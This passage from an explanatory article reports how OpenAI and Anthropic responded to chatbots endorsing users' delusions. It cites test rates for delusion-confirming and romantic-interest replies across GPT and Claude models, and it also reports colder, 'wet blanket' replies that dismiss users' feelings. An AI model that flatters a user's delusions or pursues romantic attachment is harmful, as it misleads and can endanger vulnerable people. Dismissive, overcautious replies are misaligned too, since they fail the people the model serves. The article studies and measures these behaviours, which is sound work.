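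The question has to include the evidence, because a fresh model that received only the sentence "I have made a historic discovery with a chatbot" would have good reason to dismiss the claim, even if the discovery were real. A second model may also share the first one's faults, since different companies train their models on similar text and preferences.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

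OpenAI's clearest change to training was withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In its account of the episode, the company also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, even when users' ratings are good. In August 2025 it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which interrupt a conversation but leave its history in place. It updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and later retired GPT-4o.

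Anthropic's published work, such as its replay test of older Claude conversations, has focused on whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone wrong.

The two companies' reports on newer models mostly describe tests and results. They rarely identify which change to the reward, the data or the prompt produced an improvement, so outsiders can't use them to choose between the measures discussed here. They also don't give a separate figure for escalation.

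Independent tests also show that OpenAI's models have improved. In the replay tests by Moore and colleagues, the rate for the group of behaviours that includes endorsing delusions fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. The rate for relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest, fell from 36.0% to 11.1%. Results for Claude models were less consistent, since relationship behaviours were about twice as common in Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the smaller and older Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

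Some of the safer models are also colder, as the slight rise in Sonnet 5's "wet blanket" replies suggested. In the matched conversations by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 almost never confirmed a delusion, but Haiku scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's feelings. GPT-5.5's lower score suggests that a model can refuse to confirm a delusion without being dismissive of the person.
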